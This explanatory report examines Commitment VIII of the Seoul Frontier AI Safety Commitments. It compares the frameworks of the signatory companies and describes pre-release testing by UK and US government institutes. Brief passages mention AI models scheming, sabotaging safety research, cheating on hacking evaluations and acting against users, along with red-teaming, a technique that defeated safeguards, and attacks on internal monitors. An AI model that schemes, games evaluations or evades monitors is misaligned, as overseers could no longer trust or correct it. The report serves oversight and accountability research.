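# External involvement in AI risk assessment under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

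## What the Seoul pledge asks companies to explain

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary pledges by AI companies to manage the most severe risks of their most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit, which followed a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. In Commitment VIII, each company promises to explain what part, if any, governments, academics, civil society and the public play in assessing its models and safety practices.

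Sixteen companies agreed to the text at once. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, a press release of the same day, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. In February 2025 the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported four more: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. Eleven of these twenty signatories have their headquarters in the United States, three in China, two each in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each in Canada and France. The geography matters because several clauses give a role to a signatory's "home government", meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Britain co-hosted the summit and runs one of the main government institutes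 for testing AI, yet on this definition it is home government to none of the twenty. (Google DeepMind works from London, but Google is the signatory.)

The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company finds, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the deadline as the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Most frameworks set thresholds. The company names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards or a halt if a model has it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the non-profit that first proposed such policies, found thresholds of this kind in nine of the twelve frameworks that signatories had published by December 2025.

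AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the full text, groups the pledges under three "outcomes". The first, which covers Commitments I to V, is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. The second is that companies "are accountable" for developing and deploying their models safely. It contains only Commitment VI, a promise to keep to the first five through internal governance, with assigned roles and enough resources, and it does not mention outsiders. The third, which covers Commitments VII and VIII, is that companies are "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments". The drafters therefore treated the role of outsiders in checking a company as a matter of transparency, separate from what they called accountability.

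### The wording of Commitment VIII

Signatories promise to "explain how, if at all, external actors" take part in three assessments: how risky the company's models and systems are, whether its safety framework is adequate, and whether the company adheres to it. The text lists governments, civil society, academics and the public as examples of external actors. Pairing these four groups with the three assessments gives a grid of twelve cells, filled in below with invented examples of what a company might report.

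| | Risks of the models | Adequacy of the framework | Adherence to the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governments** | A state institute tests a model for hacking ability | Officials comment on draft thresholds | Inspectors check that the promised tests took place |
| **Civil society** | A non-profit looks for signs of deception in a model | A campaign group reviews the policy | A non-profit interviews staff about a release decision |
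| **Academics** | Virologists probe a model's laboratory advice | Risk scholars criticise the reasoning behind a threshold | A university team examines internal records |
| **The public** | Users report dangerous answers for a reward | A citizens' panel discusses how much risk is acceptable | Members of the public file complaints about broken promises |

The columns are separate because a company can do well in one and badly in another. Expert testers may find every problem in a model while nobody outside the company asks whether the thresholds are set correctly. A company may also follow a poor framework exactly, or write an excellent one and ignore it. Outsiders know least about whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that it is often unclear whether they do so at all.

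The pledge introduces its four groups of external actors with "such as", which marks them as examples. A signatory therefore need not address each group, and a commercial testing firm counts as an external actor even though it fits none of them neatly. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) had already defined external actors as everyone the developer does not employ, including private companies.

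The word "involved" in Commitment VIII covers anything from an afternoon's conversation with a professor to half a year of testing. The commitment does not require a company to say how long the outsiders had, who paid them, whether they could publish their findings, or which version of the model they saw. Testers often work on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point during training, which may differ from the version the company releases. Anderljung and colleagues argue that outside scrutiny is independent only where the developer gives up some control over who the outsiders are, what they are paid, their questions and methods, their access, and what happens to the results. A company can answer Commitment VIII in full without addressing any of these points.

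The pledge also does not specify where a company should publish the explanation or how often to update it. The obvious place is the safety framework, which describes what the company intends to do in general. Another is the system card (some companies call it a model card), which a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The system card can also report what outsiders did with that particular model.

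Commitment VIII requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved. A company can therefore keep it by saying that it involves nobody, and would break it by using a dozen outside testers without disclosing them. This is weaker than the "comply or explain" rule in British corporate governance, under which a listed company may depart from the code if it gives its reasons. Commitment VIII sets no standard to depart from, and a company that involves no outsiders does not have to say why. Companies must give reasons only when they change course, because the preamble allows signatories to alter their approach to any of the eight commitments provided that they explain themselves publicly. A company that stops having its compliance checked must therefore justify the decision, but one that never had it checked does not have to.

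A framework may describe outside testing at length but not mention outside checks of adherence. On a lenient reading of the pledge, the company has done enough, because the reader may infer that there are no such checks. On a stricter reading, the company must give an answer for each of the three columns, though the answer can be "none". The stricter reading fits the pledge's wording better, since the lenient one would let a company satisfy the pledge without explaining anything.

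There are reasons to ask companies only for disclosure. Few signatories had a framework in May 2024, and few organisations were able to audit one. A disclosure requirement could apply to companies in six countries from the first day, and a company would find it awkward to publish that no outsider checks whether it follows its own policy. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. That depends on companies admitting when they have no outside checks, and on somebody reading what they publish.

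### Where the text asks for more than an explanation

Other parts of the Seoul text do ask companies to involve outsiders, with varying firmness. Under Commitment I, risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", and the possible evaluators include independent third parties, home governments and other bodies those governments choose. Under Commitment II, companies should set their thresholds "with input from trusted actors", again including home governments as appropriate. Under Commitment VII, companies promise to be publicly transparent about the first six pledges, except where publishing details would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They should still share those details with trusted actors.

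"Should" and "as appropriate" leave the decision with the company, and so does "trusted", since the text does not say whose trust is required. The industry's own reading of Commitment II is milder still, treating outside input as something to report. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up, recommends that frameworks disclose, as appropriate, how firms received outside input on thresholds.

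The firmest promise of external involvement is in the preamble, where the signatories commit to a list of current best practices. The first is "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries to find a system's weaknesses, for instance by trying to coax a model past its safeguards. External red-teaming uses testers from outside the company. The list also includes rewards for third parties who find and report vulnerabilities, and neither item is qualified by "as appropriate".

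This changes what "if at all" can mean in practice. A signatory that reported no outside involvement in assessing its models would keep Commitment VIII but break the promise of external red-teaming. The same answer in the second column would raise doubts about its compliance with Commitment II, at least if it had set thresholds without consulting anyone. Only the third column, adherence, has no other clause calling for outside involvement, so a company can answer "not at all" there without breaching any part of the text.

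### Forerunners in 2023

Little of this was new. In July 2023 seven American companies accepted voluntary commitments brokered by the Biden administration, and by that November fifteen had done so. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits companies to internal and external red-teaming, drawing on independent experts, for every major public release of a model more powerful than those then on the market. It also commits them to report publicly on each significant new model, covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing, which is roughly what a system card does. The Seoul list of best practices repeats the White House headings almost word for word but leaves out the detail beneath them. The Associated Press pointed out at the time, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023),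 that the companies had agreed to third-party oversight but nobody had specified who would audit them or hold them accountable.

The phrase "how, if at all" comes from the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of practices that companies might adopt, published days before the Bletchley summit. The paper suggested that companies tell governments and other AI companies who takes part in managing risk, "and how, if at all, third parties are involved". It also recommended giving external evaluators enough time, the ability to retrain the model securely, versions without safety mitigations, and freedom to discuss their results within limits. Finally, it recommended verification mechanisms so that outsiders could have more confidence that companies carry out their policies as intended. Of these proposals, only the request for a description became a numbered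 pledge in the Seoul text.

At Bletchley, on 2 November 2023, ten governments, the European Union and a group of leading AI companies reached an understanding on testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of that session, governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that frontier models are externally evaluated before and after deployment. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do such work. The UK government presented the outcome as a move away from leaving responsibility for determining a model's safety "solely with the companies". However, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to open their models to testing before release had not yet given the institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

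Commitment VIII is broader than the Bletchley understanding but weaker. The Bletchley understanding concerned the testing of models, the first column of the grid, and gave governments a role. The Seoul commitment also covers the adequacy of companies' frameworks and their adherence to them, and more companies signed it, but on these points they promised only to describe any external involvement.

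### A test of accountability

Announcing the commitments, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak said they would ensure that companies "provide transparency and accountability" on their plans. Political scientists distinguish the two. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the forum being whoever is entitled to an account, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The definition yields a test in four steps:

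1. Explanation: the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
2. Questioning: the forum can question the actor, and can challenge both the information and the conduct.
3. Judgement: the forum can pass judgement on the conduct.
4. Consequences: the actor may face consequences as a result.

Bovens devised this for public bodies, but little in it is specific to them, and later writers have applied it to AI. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, requires that a forum be able to request information, discuss it and impose sanctions. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications of language models, adds that there must be standards to judge by, and that the accountability relation fails if any element is missing.

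Commitment VIII covers only part of the first step. Bovens requires justification as well as description, and requires the account to be given to a specific forum, whereas an explanation on a company's website is addressed to nobody in particular. The commitment's voluntary character is no obstacle, since Bovens allows an actor to impose the obligation on itself. The pledge contains nothing on the other three steps. It gives no outsider the right to ask questions, assigns no one to judge the answers, and sets no consequence for a poor answer. Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody ever imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information".

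Outside involvement may supply what Commitment VIII leaves out, since an auditor who examines a company's records can question the company and judge its conduct. The grid's columns matter here too, because Bovens treats accountability as retrospective and classes advice before a decision as consultation or participation. Officials who comment on draft thresholds are therefore helping to make policy, while inspectors who later ask whether the company respected those thresholds are holding it to account, provided that their findings can have consequences.

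The consequence can be something other than a fine, and someone other than the inspectors can impose it. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, and points out that ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot enforce their recommendations and leave enforcement to parliaments, which can put pressure on ministers. A testing organisation with no formal powers could work in the same way if a government, a customer or a company's board acted on its reports. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments on the day they were announced and added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. California and the European Union have since passed laws that provide some of those measures.

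## What the companies' safety frameworks said about outsiders

At the end of 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had no safety framework for severe risks where they could answer Commitment VIII. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, lists twelve, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories had published nothing similar: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices but set out no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework is for AI that runs on its devices.

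By then, the six had missed the Paris deadline by ten months. They could still have answered Commitment VIII elsewhere, but two of the grid's three columns are bound to be empty for a company without a framework, because nobody can judge whether a missing document is adequate or check whether the company follows it.

A company without a framework may still have to deal with outsiders. All three Chinese signatories are among the six without one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that China's internet regulator issued in August 2023. Providers of generative AI models that could sway public opinion must register them with the regulator and pass a security assessment before release. On paper, this gives the state a larger role than Anthropic or OpenAI offers in its framework. However, the rules mainly address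 content and ordinary security problems rather than the catastrophes that the Seoul commitments are about.

METR's December 2025 count appears to be the latest to cover all twenty signatories. Mistral failed and came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades leading AI companies on their safety practices. xAI also failed, although it has a framework. The clearest changes in 2026 came from companies that revised frameworks they had already published.

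### What the twelve frameworks promised

The table below sorts the answers roughly from firmest to vaguest. The wording dates from 2025 unless the table gives another date. For every company except Anthropic and OpenAI, it comes mostly from METR's December 2025 comparison of frameworks, which quotes selected passages. "None quoted" means only that the passages METR quotes on accountability contain no such promise. The company may have made one elsewhere in its framework.

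| Company | Risks of the models | Adequacy of the framework | Adherence to the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Will seek outside experts' input on its assessments; will notify the US government if a model needs stronger protections | Board approves changes | Third-party review of procedures about once a year |
| **G42** | None quoted | External review every year | None quoted; an internal board checks compliance |
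| **Magic** | External advisers may help to run tests | External advisers give input before the board changes a threshold | None quoted |
| **OpenAI** | Third parties test models and safeguards if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | External experts help to study risks that the framework does not yet track | None promised; staff can report violations |
| **Google DeepMind** | External evaluations "as appropriate" (2026 version); aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks | None quoted | None quoted; corporate bodies review an assessment of adherence |
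| **Meta** | External experts "where appropriate" | None quoted | None quoted |
| **Cohere** | Customers may run their own tests before launching a product | None quoted | None quoted |
| **xAI** | May alert law enforcement to an imminent threat | None quoted | None quoted |
| **Microsoft** | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted; internal audit and board oversight |
| **Amazon, Naver, Nvidia** | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted |

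Anthropic and G42 made the two firmest promises, G42 on whether its framework is adequate and Anthropic on whether it follows its own. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promises a yearly external review of its framework "to ensure adequacy", which includes comparing its practices with industry standards. It leaves compliance to a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of four of its own officers, including the general counsel. In version 2.2 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic wrote a required report and sent it to the right people without assessing whether the report's conclusions were correct. A later section covers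 whether either company's reviews took place.

Magic, a small developer of coding models, made a narrower promise. It may raise the test scores at which its safety measures start to apply only with its board's approval, "with input from external security and AI safety advisers". Many companies consult experts when they first write a threshold, but Magic would also have to consult them before relaxing one, when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest.

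The conditional promises give the company more discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three of them. Anthropic promises to have external parties conduct evaluations "as appropriate", Google DeepMind uses the same phrase, and OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". Meta similarly promises to involve external experts in its risk assessment "where appropriate". None of the four companies defines these phrases, so an outsider who finds that no external testing took place cannot tell whether the company broke its promise.

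OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) describes the steps in the most detail. Every covered model first goes through automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reads the results and may ask for a "deep dive", which can include work by third-party assessors. If OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing, it will work with third parties where they are available and the work is feasible. It will also have third parties try to break a model's safeguards if it decides that the release warrants this and high-quality testing is available. The committee may also ask independent experts for their opinion on the evidence.

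This sequence is a problem because outsiders come in only after an internal judgement that they are needed. If the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, OpenAI may never call in the people who could have found it. It can call them in on other grounds, but it doesn't have to. Some discretion is still reasonable, since few organisations can do this kind of work, companies release models often, and a minor update may not deserve weeks of outside testing. "Feasible" can also refer to a real constraint. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company retrained its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. The work took so many resources that OpenAI asked third parties to review its methods and results over several weeks rather than repeat the experiment.

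OpenAI promises nothing in the third column, where discretion is harder to defend. It introduces its accountability measures by saying that the public, governments and other companies should be able to "trust in our adherence to this policy". It lists four forms of transparency and external participation: publishing results, third-party testing of models, third-party testing of safeguards, and expert opinions for the committee. All four concern the models. Employees can report suspected violations internally, but no outsider checks whether OpenAI did what it promised.

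Google DeepMind comes closest to the structure of Commitment VIII. At least once a year, it assesses whether its framework is appropriate and whether the company has followed it (the grid's second and third columns). The only reviewers it names for this assessment are "the appropriate corporate governance bodies". It also "aims" to share information with government authorities if a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

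For the remaining companies, METR's passages on accountability mostly describe insiders. Amazon's senior leadership reviews test results before a release. Naver has a working group that passes risks up to its board, and Nvidia interviews its own engineers. Microsoft refers to "independent internal audit", where the auditors are independent of the managers they examine but still work for Microsoft. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, is unusual in giving a role to its customers, who may test a system before they launch it. These customers have a stronger interest in whether the product works for them than in risks to other people.

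METR records "accountability" as present in all twelve frameworks, but its category includes internal as well as external oversight, so a company qualifies by naming the executives who approve a release. Most of what METR counts would not meet Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires a forum to which the company answers.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged the frameworks much more harshly in a scoring exercise from the same month, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, applied each one to all twelve frameworks, and published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. On governance, which includes audit and other checks on a company's decisions, the median company scored 20 per cent. They concluded that mechanisms for independent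 oversight were "largely absent". Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and a company where nobody checks compliance will have few records ready for an outsider to examine.

Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment was present in writing, and they accept that a company may do more or less than it has written down. Some of the scoring is also a matter of judgement. Still, immature science seems unlikely to explain the low marks. A company that adopted the best governance practice of each of its peers would score 75 per cent, far above the median, and this gap was wider for governance than for any other part of the assessment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because governance can borrow from other industries, while parts of AI risk analysis still need new methods. If so, companies could already commit to outside review.

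### Anthropic's policy in all twelve cells

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. The table's full grid includes version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July. The "Risk Reports" it mentions are new documents in which Anthropic explains, every three to six months, how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it considers the risks justified.

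| | Risks of the models | Adequacy of the framework | Adherence to the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governments** | No role by name, though unspecified "external parties" may run evaluations | No present role; Anthropic recommends that third parties, perhaps regulators, should one day judge developers' safety arguments | No role by name |
| **Civil society** | A qualified non-profit could review a Risk Report | Reviewers can criticise the reasoning in a Risk Report, but have no say over the policy | A non-profit could carry out the yearly procedural review |
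| **Academics** | A university group could review a Risk Report on the same terms | As for civil society | A university group could carry out the yearly procedural review |
| **The public** | Participants in bug bounty programmes earn rewards for finding ways past safeguards | Anyone can read the policy and its change log, but there is no procedure for comments | Anthropic "may" announce a serious breach; the procedure for reporting breaches is for staff |

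The rows for civil society and academics are almost identical because Anthropic organises its promises by task and seldom specifies who will do the work. This is a sensible way to write a policy, but readers can't tell which of the four groups will be involved. The government row is the emptiest. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body whenever a model required more than the company's basic level of protection, but version 3.4 has no such promise. Anthropic plans to share advice with policymakers on detecting and responding to new biological and chemical threats, but this gives officials no part in assessing its models.

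Anthropic kept the yearly procedural review almost word for word but changed much of the policy under review. In version 2.2, it committed to restricting the release and further development of a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy leaves an outside reviewer with fewer firm obligations to check. For example, the goals in Anthropic's new safety roadmap are public but "not hard commitments".

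The main addition is external review of the Risk Reports. Reviewers receive a nearly unredacted version. They assess whether the information is sufficient and the reasoning sound, explain where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce the risks, and comment on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings within 30 days. They may publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

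Anthropic also sets conditions for the reviewers' independence. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors must also have no close personal relationships with anyone there. The organisation's income and reputation should not depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. This last condition addresses a familiar problem in auditing, that an auditor who needs the client's next contract has a reason to be lenient. However, Anthropic sets no such conditions for whoever carries out the yearly procedural review, and does not promise to publish the result.

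External review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this "a very high bar". A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. Anthropic can therefore avoid compulsory review by publishing enough for readers to judge, which is a reasonable exchange. It is less satisfactory that the company decides whether a model is highly capable, and that a heavily redacted report on a model just below that threshold needs no external review.

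Anthropic later amended the process twice. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's version log, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, gained the power to request an external review and to approve the choice of reviewers. The trust can now order a review when neither condition holds, so the company's executives no longer make the final decision. In July, Anthropic clarified that it may divide a report among several reviewers according to their expertise, provided that at least one of them sees each part. This lets a biologist concentrate on biology, but it may also mean that no outsider reads the whole report.

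The timing also limits what reviewers can influence. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the trust, and the reviewers receive it up to a week after that. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the external review before the board's own review, and may later require this. Until then, external reviewers mostly judge decisions that the executives have already made. By Bovens's test, this is closer to accountability than consultation, but the findings may arrive after a model is in use.

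Anthropic also softened other promises. In 2025, it promised to seek input from external experts while developing and conducting its assessments. It now "usually" seeks feedback on its draft Risk Reports from trusted outsiders, and the executives receive any feedback that has arrived before they decide. It had also promised to periodically publish information about internal reports of possible breaches. Under the new policy, it must inform the board of a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but informing the public is optional. However, each Risk Report must disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one, so readers should still learn of some failures.

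### Other changes in 2026

OpenAI kept its *Preparedness Framework* and in May 2026 published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It names the outsiders whose feedback OpenAI may use to identify risks: academic researchers, independent experts, industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, the US government, the European Commission and other government agencies. This list is much closer to the one in Commitment VIII than anything in the older framework, although it omits civil society and the public. The new framework is no firmer than the old one about whether OpenAI will consult outsiders. OpenAI considers their feedback "where appropriate", and when it later decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable,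 it takes external experts' recommendations "as available and appropriate".

OpenAI's framework is firmer about outside checks on computer security, where it refers to SOC 2 Type II evaluations. In these, independent auditors examine whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. The rest of the framework lacks this kind of regular outside check on whether the company follows its own procedures. The difference probably has less to do with willingness than with the fact that security already has an established standard, firms that audit against it, and business customers who ask to see the result.

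The most ambitious promises of 2026 about adherence came from chief executives, outside the frameworks. After Anthropic's July revision, Dario Amodei said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded assessments, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues report that he considered such evaluators key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI then committed to similar access, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Such statements can be bolder than a framework but are easier to abandon. For example, Anthropic has to record any change to its policy in a public log, but this rule doesn't cover Amodei's statements.

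### What OpenAI told the OECD

Companies have also explained their practices by answering a questionnaire under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes their answers. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is dated the same month as its *Preparedness Framework* but gives a much fuller account of the company's dealings with outsiders.

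It named METR, Apollo Research, and the American and British government institutes as organisations it had worked with to test models. It said that Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 model for scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and that METR had tested how well the model could work autonomously and do AI research. It also said that before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI had worked with more than 100 external red-teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages and used successive versions of the model over several months. The framework's promises about third parties include none of these names or numbers.

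Part of the explanation is that the questionnaire includes a direct question on whether the company uses independent external expertise to identify, assess and evaluate risks "and if yes, how", which is very close to the wording of Commitment VIII. Companies also risk less by describing past work. A company that reports having worked with METR last year has promised nothing about next year, whereas people can check whether it keeps a commitment in its framework. Stelling and colleagues also note that California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives the developer's lawyers a good reason to prefer qualified wording such as "as appropriate".

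Weak wording in a framework is a poor guide to how much outside testing a company does. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing", even though OpenAI's framework makes such testing optional. The wording matters more when a company changes its practices. If OpenAI stopped using outside testers, its OECD report would still accurately describe what it had done before, and critics would have little basis in the framework for objecting. The OECD's question about independent expertise also covers only risks, so OpenAI could answer it without saying who, if anyone, checks that it follows its framework.

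## Testing by government institutes

Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly given unreleased models to government institutes, although neither company's safety framework guarantees the institutes a role. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed in February 2025. Its American counterpart, a centre within the Department of Commerce, began as the US AI Safety Institute.

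Both bodies mainly assess the risks of the models, the first column of the grid. They measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. They seldom report on whether a company has set its thresholds correctly or followed its own framework.

### From agreement to publication

AISI tests companies' models with their consent. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It cannot compel either company to hand over a model, but it does choose which models to ask for. In October 2024, AISI said it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models of the day. A small institute cannot test everything, and a dangerous new ability will probably appear in such systems first.

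The company then supplies a version of the model, often a checkpoint. For example, AISI studied a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether it would act against its users' intentions.

The company and the tester also have to agree on which safeguards stay on. Developers usually release their models with classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, explains that AISI can turn these off as a trusted partner. Testing with the filters on shows how hard the product is to misuse, while testing with them off shows what the model could do for somebody who had got past the filters or stolen the model. The unfiltered results matter partly because filters are unreliable. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that defeated even the best-defended systems.

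Institutes have little time to test a model. In November 2026, AISI had four days with a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The amount of computing matters as much as the time, because an AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself over many steps, often succeeds only after a long search. AISI has found that raising the usual cap on computing changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A hurried test can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Cheating can have the opposite effect, by giving a model a higher score than its abilities justify. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in every one of its evaluations of hacking ability.

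In November 2024, AISI listed its areas of testing as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, the ability to act autonomously, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society. It has since added tests of whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. It also tests company safety systems beyond the model itself, by attacking the internal monitors that companies use to watch their models.

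State testers can also draw on knowledge that other outsiders lack. AISI argued in 2024 that government evaluators are unusually well placed to use national security information in their tests. It designs its hacking tests, for example, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. A university or non-profit would struggle to get similar help.

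When testing ends, the institute gives its findings to the company privately. The company decides what to do about them, and the institute cannot delay a release. Some companies have fixed weaknesses that government testers found, as a later section describes.

Publication is the last step, and for a long time AISI published little. When the British business magazine Raconteur profiled it, AISI had published only two detailed evaluations. It had also tested 22 models without naming them, making 1.8 million attempts to get past safeguards or have the models carry out forbidden tasks. Every model proved vulnerable, and AISI recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. These figures show that the industry has a problem, but nobody can use them to question a particular company. AISI may have had to keep the models anonymous to get access to them. It has since published more results that name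 the models.

### The first joint tests

In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and to share research, staff and access to models. That August, the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then ran two joint tests, publishing results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

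Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better than other models in biological research, engineering and reasoning, according to Raconteur, but its safeguards were less robust, and the testers found several ways around them. OpenAI's o1 scored below the company's earlier GPT-4o on general reasoning and coding, and about the same in technical areas such as biology. But o1 did better at hacking, solving 45 per cent of 40 public challenges, according to the institutes' joint report, against 35 per cent for the best earlier model they had tried.

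Both companies received the findings before releasing their models, so they could have acted on them. The institutes published the findings four weeks after Anthropic released its model and thirteen days after OpenAI released o1. They called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources, and they did not rule on whether either model was safe to release. In Bovens's terms, the institutes provided information on which to base a judgement but left the judgement to the companies.

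In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its priorities. It would still run voluntary tests with developers, concentrating on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It would also assess foreign rivals' AI systems and guard against other governments' regulation of American technology where Lutnick considered it burdensome. That last task gives CAISI a reason to side with American companies abroad, which is in tension with testing them at home.

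CAISI and AISI continued to work together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which is not a signatory. They found that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading American models. The US centre appears to have changed its name again since then. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* referred to a partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

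### Which companies gave access

The table below draws on AISI's announcements and press reports. Its last column refers to a dispute between the US and UK governments over access, covered at the end of this section.

| Signatory | Tested before release | Also tested by AISI | Kept from AISI in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (AISI and the US centre); Claude Opus 4.5 (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1; reportedly Claude Opus 5.5 |
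| **OpenAI** | o1 (AISI and the US centre); GPT-6.2 Astra (AISI) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Reportedly GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| **Zhipu AI** | None announced | GLM-5.2 | None reported |

Two other signatories have partnerships with AISI. Google DeepMind extended a research agreement in December 2025 (a later section covers the dispute over when AISI got access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model). Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to collaborate on evaluating high-risk abilities and testing safeguards. The titles and summaries in AISI's index of posts, which runs from February 2024 to October 2026, name none of the other fifteen signatories or their models. Some of the unnamed models that AISI tested may be theirs, but the public cannot tell which.

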